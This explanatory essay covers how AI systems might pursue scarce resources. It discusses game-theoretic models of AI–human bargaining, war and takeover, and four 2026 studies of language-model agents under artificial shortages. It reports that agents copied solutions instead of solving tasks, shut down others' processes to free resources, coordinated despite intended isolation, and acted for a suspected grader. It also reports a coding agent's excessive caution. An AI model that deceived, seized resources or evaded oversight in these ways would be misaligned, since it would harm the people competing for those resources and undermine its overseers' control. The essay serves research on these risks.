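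Factories can't produce more human approval, so an agent that needs it to gain access could earn trust with good work, pay someone, or offer a favour in return. It could also lie or steal a password, which may be quicker. Scarce access therefore gives an agent reasons to cooperate with people and, if it has no scruples, reasons to deceive them.

Dependence on people also gives an AI system a reason to avoid open conflict. *Game Theory*, a post on a personal blog, argues that a superintelligent AI would at first need working human supply chains, so it would gain far more by cooperating than by attacking. The post estimates that cooperation would give the AI roughly a thousand times as much computing over this period. That figure depends on the post's own model, but the underlying point is plausible, since an AI that destroyed the only factories able to replace its chips would gradually lose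 computing capacity as those chips wore out. The post says that different dynamics would apply once the AI could manage without those supply chains, so this reason to avoid conflict is temporary.

### Separate copies and distant matter

Delay affects how much of the universe is useful to an AI. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so a signal takes at least 2.6 seconds to go there and back. If an operator put half of a language model's layers on the Moon, each token would require a round trip. The model would generate about 0.4 tokens a second, compared with 137 on a single GPU on Earth. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience each round trip as about a month.

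Separate copies have no such problem. An operator could send a copy to the Moon with a million molecules to test and ask for a weekly report. Even on Mars, where a signal's round trip can take about 45 minutes, a copy that stopped work once a week to wait for a reply would lose less than half a percent of its time.

An agent that wants to be one very fast mind has strong reasons to want chips, power and cooling close together, and much less reason to want computers on Mars. If it can achieve its goal through separate copies, almost any matter it can reach could be useful. Calculating digits of π probably falls between these cases, because parts of the work can run separately but the machines have to exchange a lot of data.

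An agent that brings distant materials home faces the delay only once, during transport, instead of with every thought. If it instead places copies of itself far away, they could stop sharing its goals, like the governors in Sandberg's comparison with an empire. An agent that could not trust its copies might prefer to make fewer or keep them nearby, even if that left a lot of matter unused.

### When efficiency can replace acquisition

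An agent that needs more computing power can acquire more hardware or use its existing hardware more efficiently. DeepSeek's smaller cache shows how much the second option can save, since no operator could have matched the saving by buying a few more GPUs. A better design is also non-rival, so an agent that finds one deprives others only of the processor time it spent searching.

A better design costs about the same to develop whether it runs on ten chips or a million. Suppose $10 million of research would get 20% more work out of every chip, and a chip costs $50,000. For an owner of 1,000 chips, the improvement is worth 200 extra chips, or $10 million, so buying the chips would be just as good. For an owner of 100,000 chips, it is worth $1 billion. Large operators therefore have the most reason to improve efficiency, while a small agent without research skills might do better to ask for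 more hardware.

Greater efficiency does not always reduce the wish for hardware. Suppose an agent doubles the useful work it gets from each chip:

- If it has a satiable goal and already had the equivalent of 5k, the value of one more chip falls by almost 99%. Efficiency has replaced acquisition.
- If its value is proportional to the work it gets done, the value of one more chip doubles. It now has a stronger reason to acquire hardware, much as cheaper steam power gave Britain more reasons to burn coal.

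A satiable agent that is still very short of resources also gains more from an extra chip after the improvement. With this formula, this holds only below about 0.7k.

Greater efficiency does little to relieve some shortages. Better software cannot make a five-year survival trial finish in two years or send a signal faster than light. Efficiency can help with delay indirectly, because smaller machines fit more computation into the same few metres. Hardware efficiency also has limits, so an agent with an endless goal would eventually have to look for more matter and energy.

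### Living apart

An AI that wants a lot of matter would not necessarily want the matter that people use. Mkualquiera, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, proposes in *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* that artificial superintelligence (ASI) and humanity would end up with separate economies. The ASI's economy would become too fast and complicated for people to take part in, and it would move to places that suit computers, such as orbital platforms, the deep ocean or asteroids. People would go on trading food, care, crafts and art with each other, and it might seem to their descendants as if ASI had never happened.

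On this view, the greatest danger is forcing an ASI to stay in the human economy and serve it, because the ASI would then compete with people for the things they need.

The post says that the ASI would use resources that humans hardly value. It gives these resources joke names such as "hyperwaffles", since we could not understand the real ones, which makes the claim hard to assess. We may not understand what an ASI computes, but it would need hardware and energy to compute it. One commenter pointed out that humans' more refined wants have also required huge amounts of farming and strip-mining.

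The proposal is more convincing about quantities. In reply to the same commenter, mkualquiera notes that Earth has only about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass-energy. Sunlight is an even better example, because Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. An AI already established in space could leave us all of our sunlight and still have nearly all of that output available.

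But an AI built on Earth would find Earth's resources the easiest to reach, and the mines, power stations and chip factories are here too. One commenter imagines an ASI that destroys Earth's biosphere by blocking out the sun for one year or ten to increase its computing power, and only later learns how to get what it wants without destroying another. Earth's tiny share of the solar system's resources would not protect it in this case, because the AI would use the nearest resources first.

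Running faster makes it harder to wait for new physical resources. If an asteroid mine takes five years to build, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed has to wait 5,000 subjective years for it. A slow, patient mind could wait more easily.

mkualquiera accepts much of this. Separation describes how things might end up, and the transition would be "extremely dangerous". It could also fail if the ASI ran short of resources early on, needed something irreplaceable that only humans had, or valued human resources for their own sake. Early shortages seem likely, given today's queues for memory, transformers and grid connections. mkualquiera concludes that it would be best not to build ASI at all, but expects somebody to do so by accident.

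### Bargaining over the same resources

Wanting the same resources does not have to lead to a fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model from the study of war to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. Two sides, A and B, want shares of a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of the pot. Their expected results from war are:

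A: p(1 − d)

B: (1 − p)(1 − d)

If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from a war. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pot is therefore at least as good as war for both sides. The width of this range always equals d, the amount the war would destroy.

Satiable goals make peace much easier in this model. Suppose A is an AI with the satiable goal described above, and k is 5% of the pot. War would give A about a 50% chance of everything it wants. A guaranteed 3.5% of the pot would have the same expected value, so A should prefer any larger share to fighting. An AI whose value was proportional to its resources would fight unless it got at least 40%.

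War can still happen if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from a war, and no deal can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI systems because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and people may not believe an AI could be a serious opponent. Either side might also bluff.

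A deal may also fail to last if one side is getting stronger. Suppose a new pot worth 1 appears every year for 11 years, and whoever wins a war keeps all the remaining pots, less the 20% that the war destroys. Humanity would have a 70% chance of winning this year but only 30% from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 11, or 6.16, to humanity. If it waits, the AI can demand at least 0.56 of each later pot, which leaves humanity at most 0.44. Even if the AI gave up the whole pot this year, humanity would get no more than 1 + 10 × 0.44, or 5.4, which is less than it would expect from fighting now.

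Humanity would therefore do better to attack at once, although both sides would prefer a fixed split of 60% for humanity and 40% for the AI over all 11 years. The AI could offer this split, but humanity would have no reason to believe that the AI would honor it once it was stronger. The resources that AI systems would seek, such as more processors, make the problem worse because they would help an AI with its work and also improve its chances in a war. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow to keep the balance of power steadier.

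Deals in this model can also be unfair. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources at stake, any deal both sides would accept would leave humanity with about 1% to 2% of them. People use about a third of the world's land for farming alone, so a peaceful bargain could still be a disaster. Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are far more powerful than humanity, and compares a conflict with them to people stepping on anthills.

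Human enemies often limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems might have no civilians or territory, and their data centres might stand inside human cities. Goldstein therefore suggests giving AI systems a state with its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. He also suggests letting them own property and make contracts, because countries that trade with each other may be less likely to go to war.

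An Antarctic state would be a negotiated version of mkualquiera's separation. It would have plenty of cold air for cooling but no chip factories and hardly any power stations. The AI systems would depend on the other side of the border for chips, spare parts and paying customers, so both sides would lose something in a war, at least until the AI systems could make everything themselves.

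## How AI agents have behaved when resources were short

The predictions about how AI systems would pursue resources have come mostly from theory. Four studies from 2026 put language-model agents in artificial shortages and recorded how the agents behaved.

An agent manages a budget when it decides how to use what it has, and seeks resources when it tries to get more. A student who makes $50 last until Friday is managing a budget. She would be seeking resources within the rules if she took an evening job, and outside them if she stole from her flatmate. Instrumental convergence is a claim about seeking resources, so we can learn little about it from how carefully an agent uses what it has.

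### Spending a fixed budget

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, tested eight language models from 2025 as agents in programming contests where every token cost credits. Each contest had 12 problems, worth 54 points in total. Each agent had 20 million credits and had to stop if it used them up. The price of a token depended on what the model's developer charged for it. Running a test cost 10 credits, and a hint cost between 500 and 1,500. The contest can also charge for time, but they turned this off when they compared models, because commercial services respond at different speeds.

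| Model | Average score | Credits used | Share of budget | Points per million credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 14.0 | 13.8 million | 69% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-Codex (OpenAI) | 9.4 | 4.7 million | 24% | 2.0 |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | 2.3 | 7.2 million | 36% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 1.6 | 11.7 million | 59% | 0.1 |

GPT-5-Codex got twice as many points per credit as Gemini but usually lost to it, because unspent credits counted only as a tie-breaker. GPT-5-Codex mostly attempted problems it was likely to solve and left three-quarters of its budget unspent. Its best single score was 29, against 19 for Gemini, so Zhou and colleagues attribute its lower average to excessive caution rather than lack of ability.

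The caution probably came from training. In three runs of the hardest contest, the general version of GPT-5 averaged 20.3 points and used 14 million credits, while GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI specialised for coding, averaged 8.0 points and used 8 million. Instructions seem to have mattered less. When Zhou and colleagues told Gemini to play more aggressively, its score rose only from 13.2 to 14.7.

The agents also made some poor choices, such as rarely buying hints when they were stuck. In a separate test of how hard the problems were, Gemini failed to solve one problem in 37 attempts and spent 10.2 million credits on it, enough for about 6,800 of the most expensive hints. A hint might not have helped, though, since Qwen3-235B spent 560,000 credits on hints and still did badly.

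Zhou and colleagues also tested groups of OpenAI's Codex agents with three spending styles. One group ran as many agents in parallel as possible and finished quickly, but it used much of its budget on messages between agents and scored 3. A second group worked cautiously, one step at a time, and scored 8 but took 300 minutes. A third adjusted its style to the remaining budget and also scored 8, in much less time. The researchers assigned these styles, so the test measures how well each one works, not which one an agent would pick.

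### Shortages that changed little

Zhou and colleagues repeated one contest with half the original budget and with twice the original budget. Gemini's score fell from 13.2 to 8.3 with half the credits, but was 13.0 with twice as many. At the original budget, Gemini already had about as many credits as it could use, and its lack of skill limited its score more than its budget did.

GPT-5-Codex scored 12.0 with the normal budget but 4.3 with both the small and the large one. A shortage of credits can't explain that pattern, and each test consisted of only three runs, so the difference is probably due to chance. Most of the weaker models scored between 0 and 3 points whatever their budget.

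Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, created a small economy in which agents spend energy to think and earn it by answering questions. Three of its five agents ran models with about 4 billion weights, and the others ran models with 8 and 9 billion. Every token cost energy:

energy = 0.015 × tokens × √(billions of weights)

A 3,000-token answer therefore used 90 units of energy for a 4-billion-weight agent and 135 for the 9-billion-weight agent. Each day, for up to 30 days, an agent could attempt one job, donate energy or do nothing. A job was a multiple-choice question worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty, and agents that solved the same one split the reward. An agent with no energy left stopped until another agent donated some. Hansen and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive version and the total energy of all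 the agents in the cooperative version.

They then cut the number of jobs from 12 a day to 6, expecting the agents to struggle.

| Average days active, out of 30 | 12 jobs a day | 6 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive: small agents | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Competitive: 8-billion-weight agent | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Competitive: 9-billion-weight agent | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Cooperative: small agents | 27.5 | 27.9 |
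| Cooperative: 8-billion-weight agent | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Cooperative: 9-billion-weight agent | 10.4 | 9.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter agent lost about five active days in both versions, but the other four changed little. Total active days across all five agents fell by only 3% in the competitive version and 4% in the cooperative one.

This result is partly explained by the number of agents. Five agents can attempt at most five jobs a day, so six jobs were still enough for everyone to have one. The best jobs did become scarcer, since there were two hard ones a day instead of four. In the competitive version, agents chose the same job 17.2 times per run, up from 12.8.

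A shorter list of jobs also took less energy to think about. In the cooperative version, two of the small agents used less energy deciding, tried more hard jobs and solved a larger share of them. They went from losing energy overall to gaining it. Hansen and colleagues are cautious about this explanation, since they ran each version only five times and the results varied widely between runs.

The energy deducted per token mattered much more than the number of jobs. In another test, with 12 jobs a day, Hansen and colleagues removed the part of this deduction that depended on model size, which halved the energy per token for the small agents and cut it by two-thirds for the largest. Every agent in both versions then stayed active for all 30 days. The larger models still used roughly twice as much energy as the small ones because they generated more tokens.

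### Crowding a shared resource

Agents can also waste a resource by all going for it at once. When Hansen and colleagues stopped agents from recommending jobs to each other, clashes in the competitive version rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that could not talk to each other. In every round, seven agents each chose whether to try to use a resource or hold back, like drivers of seven electric cars deciding whether to go to a station with two chargers. If more agents tried than the resource had room for, it was overloaded. Agents scored a point for trying when there was room or for holding back during an overload, and lost a point otherwise.

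The agents ran small, old models such as GPT-2. Each model received a list of how many agents had tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicted the next number. Separate code, which knew the capacity, turned this prediction into a probability f that everyone who tried would fit. It then combined f with the agent's disposition, p:

chance of trying = p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

If f is 0.8, an agent with a p of 1 follows the prediction and tries 80% of the time, while a contrarian with a p of 0 tries 20% of the time. In the versions with learning, p could change over time.

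In the simplest version, agents made no predictions. Each decided at random whether to try to use the resource, with a probability set by the capacity. With room for two of the seven agents, each tried two times in seven, which by the binomial formula overloads the resource 32% of the time. Even so, this version caused less overload than any other when there was room for three agents or fewer. Agents that learned did worst when their models were identical, because they tended to make the same choice, but they also did badly when their models differed.

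Forming groups helped the agents. Johnson added code that let them join others with similar dispositions, and they usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one left over. This split limited how many were likely to arrive at the same time.

With room for four or more, the ranking reversed. Learning agents with different models had almost no overloads, whereas agents flipping coins would still overload the resource 36% of the time with room for five. Forming groups now made overloads slightly more common. The change comes from the size of the groups. When opposing groups of three take turns, demand is usually three or four, which is too much for two places but fits easily into five. Johnson also tested 11 and 15 agents and again found the turning point at a capacity of about half the number of agents. Among 15 agents, forming groups cut overload by 12 percentage points when there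 was room for six and raised it by 9 points when there was room for ten.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the other agents because setting the coins requires knowing both the capacity and the number of agents, and the models had neither figure. Agents can also avoid overload while leaving capacity unused, as when three or four use a resource with room for five.

Johnson emphasises that some individual agents benefited from the shortage. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet grouped agents that followed their models' predictions won 84% of the time. Agents could also win by holding back during an overload, and the grouped agents probably won most of these rounds that way rather than by seizing the resource.

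### Bidding for one machine

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate tasks and a machine that only one agent could use at a time. Each agent had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, so it needed to run the original to learn how the program behaved. Each agent worked through up to four tasks, normally with 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task.

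Agents requested a place in the queue and up to five minutes of machine time, and offered a price. They gave reasons for their requests, could send private messages, and then voted on the order. When its turn began, each agent with a place paid the price it had offered. Time spent queueing, unlike time spent negotiating, counted toward an agent's 25 minutes, so if all five agents received five-minute turns, the last would spend 20 minutes waiting.

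Kumar and colleagues told the agents that the highest bid should generally win but did not say how to settle ties or whether to make deals. The agents often put the shortest job first, a standard rule in computer science. Some made more lasting arrangements, such as taking turns or giving way now in return for a better place later. An agent that kept an earlier promise explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". One agent proposed settling ties by task number, and another later cited this as an established rule.

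Kumar and colleagues used three language models to classify each round of negotiation. One of the three, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also among the models they tested. These are some of the results for the first task:

| Share of rounds with | Claude Opus 5 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest job first | 44% | 26% | 41% | 14% |
| Concern for reputation | 30% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
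| Exchange of favours over time | 19% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Formation of a coalition | 14% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

With some models, coalitions also favoured a member over an outsider with a similar claim, in up to 6% of rounds.

Without lasting memory, GLM-5.3 agents formed no coalitions and exchanged no favours. Even agents with memory tended to shift from making deals to outbidding one another. GLM-5.3's median winning bid rose from 350 credits in the first quarter of a run to 625 in the last.

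Deadlines first made agents bid more and later seemed to make some give up. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadline bid 101 credits on average, while those with more time bid 46. In the third task, those close to their deadline bid 70 and the others 225. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to recognise when too little time remained to finish. In the fourth task, both groups bid about the same.

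In another test, one agent started with more money than the others, at 1,500 credits. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent came first in 45% of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its budget, but in only 11% once it had less than a third. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the corresponding figures were 84% and 53%. The extra money therefore helped in both cases, but the GLM-5.3 agent spent it too early.

It is unclear whether any of these arrangements helped the agents do their work. The tasks were so hard that no model completed one during the first round, and Kumar and colleagues did not compare the auction with a central scheduler.

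### Wanting, obeying and imitating

An agent may try to get a resource because the resource helps it reach its goal, because it is following an instruction, or because it is imitating people in its training text. These explanations can overlap, and the agent's instructions make them hard to separate.

| Study | How agents could get more | Instructions about resources |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | They couldn't | Solving problems matters much more than saving credits |
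| Hansen and colleagues | Jobs and donations | Stay active, and maximise your own or the group's energy |
| Johnson | By trying for a place | None; the models only continued a list of numbers |
| Kumar and colleagues | By bidding and making deals | Ask for what the task needs, and let price settle most conflicts |

In *The Energy Society*, agents pursued energy because Hansen and colleagues had told them to. In the competitive version with 12 jobs, no agent donated any. When the goal changed to the group's total energy, one small agent spent 29% of its turns donating and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. Both versions included an instruction to survive, so this agent did not put staying active above everything else. Most donations went to the larger models, which usually earned less energy than they spent, so donating often left the group worse off.

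Obedience to instructions explains Zhou and colleagues' results less well. They told agents to put solving problems far ahead of saving credits, but GPT-5-Codex still left most of its credits unspent. Careful coding habits from its training are a more likely explanation than a wish to save.

The models in Johnson's agents predicted numbers, and separate code turned those predictions into actions, so the agents did not want anything in a meaningful sense. The experiment shows that a shortage can cause trouble even when no agent seeks resources for itself.

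*SCARCE* comes closest to testing whether agents seek resources as a means to another goal. The agents had to rebuild a program, and machine time was useful only for that. They competed for time while they could use it, and some stopped when they could not, as a sensible planner would. But Kumar and colleagues had explained to the agents why machine time mattered and told them not to ask for more than they needed. The researchers had also told the agents that they might meet again and should study what persuaded the others. This makes the favours and reputations less spontaneous than they first appear, although the agents worked out the particular deals themselves.

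Imitation could also explain much of this behaviour. Human writing often describes people queueing, trading favours and breaking promises, and a model could reproduce these patterns without working out that they would help it. The need for memory fits either explanation, since both a calculating agent and an imitator need to know who owes whom a favour. Researchers could test the two explanations by changing the rules so that returning favours no longer helped, then checking whether the agents stopped doing it.

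### Taking more than the rules allow

All four studies are mainly about dividing resources within rules. Zhou and colleagues' agents had no way to earn credits, and Johnson's could only try or hold back. In *SCARCE*, an agent could not run ordinary commands outside its turn. None of these agents had a realistic chance to take computing power they hadn't been assigned, so the results can't show whether they would have taken it.

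Hansen and colleagues let their agents spend 10 units of energy to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times across all the runs and only in the competitive version. This is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage used up the agent's turn. An agent that spoiled one of 12 jobs gave up a day's earnings and barely hurt its rivals. The agents were less restrained in ways that did not use up a turn. In the competitive version, they more often recommended the same job to several rivals, which would make the rivals split the reward, and they sometimes asked for donations.

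Some agents break rules when they can. In an early trial of *SCARCE* with different tasks and open internet access, GLM-5.3 agents copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks themselves. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which agents shut down other programs' work to free up a resource, and they compare their results to a recent incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents there set up a shared message board and made rules for managing shared files, although the company had meant to isolate them.

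An artificial shortage may also fail to convince the agents. Some GLM-5.3 agents with no time left reasoned that the situation was probably a test of whether they would make a dishonest bid, and they may then have acted as they thought a grader would want. An agent that runs out of "energy" just misses some turns in a simulation. Real shortages last longer and have much higher stakes, and an agent's owner may profit if the agent gets more than its share.

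Other studies only partly settle how general these findings are. Johnson reports that a follow-up with Dhwanil Mori used large commercial models in the same game and found that more capable models did worse. This supports the original result, though not independently, because Johnson worked on both studies. Hansen and colleagues cite one earlier simulation in which pressure to survive made debating agents too competitive and worsened their work, and another in which scarce resources led a simulated society to become more cooperative.

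In a more direct test, researchers would give agents an ordinary task without mentioning resources, and leave extra computing power that the agents could use but that was clearly assigned to someone else. The researchers could then vary how much the extra power would help. Agents that took it only when it helped would probably be using it as a means to complete the task, while agents that took it even when it was useless might be acting out of habit.
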